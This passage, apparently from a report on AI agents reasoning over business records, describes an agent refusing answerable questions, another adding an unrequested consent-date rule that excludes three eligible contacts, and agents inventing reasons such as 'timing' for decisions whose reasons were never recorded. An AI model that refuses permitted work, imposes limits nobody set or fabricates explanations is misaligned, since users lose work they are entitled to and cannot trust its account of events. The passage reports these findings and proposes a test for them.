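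An agent asked to explain a past decision can also decline to give a reason, but how often it declines is a poor sign of its judgement. In the test by Gruenbaum and colleagues, every question had an answer, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 declined in 14 of its 24 runs without code. The strongest agents never declined on the two questions they nearly always got wrong.

Instructions that state a task's purpose can help. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent had to decide which contacts in a business's database were eligible for marketing. When its instructions specified the purpose, it excluded people whose consent was recorded as "verbal - to confirm" or left blank. In one run, it also excluded three people marked as having consented, because the records gave no date, although its instructions didn't require one. The researchers found that the agent could make such judgements throughout, but acted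 on them only when the purpose was specified. The gaps in these records were easy to see, whereas an approved discount with no mention of a call looks complete.

To test for this, a company can choose a question about a past decision that the agent answers correctly, remove the call recording that contains the reason, and ask the question again. The agent should now say that the reason isn't in the records. If it gives a reason such as "timing" instead, it is likely to do the same for decisions whose reasons nobody recorded.
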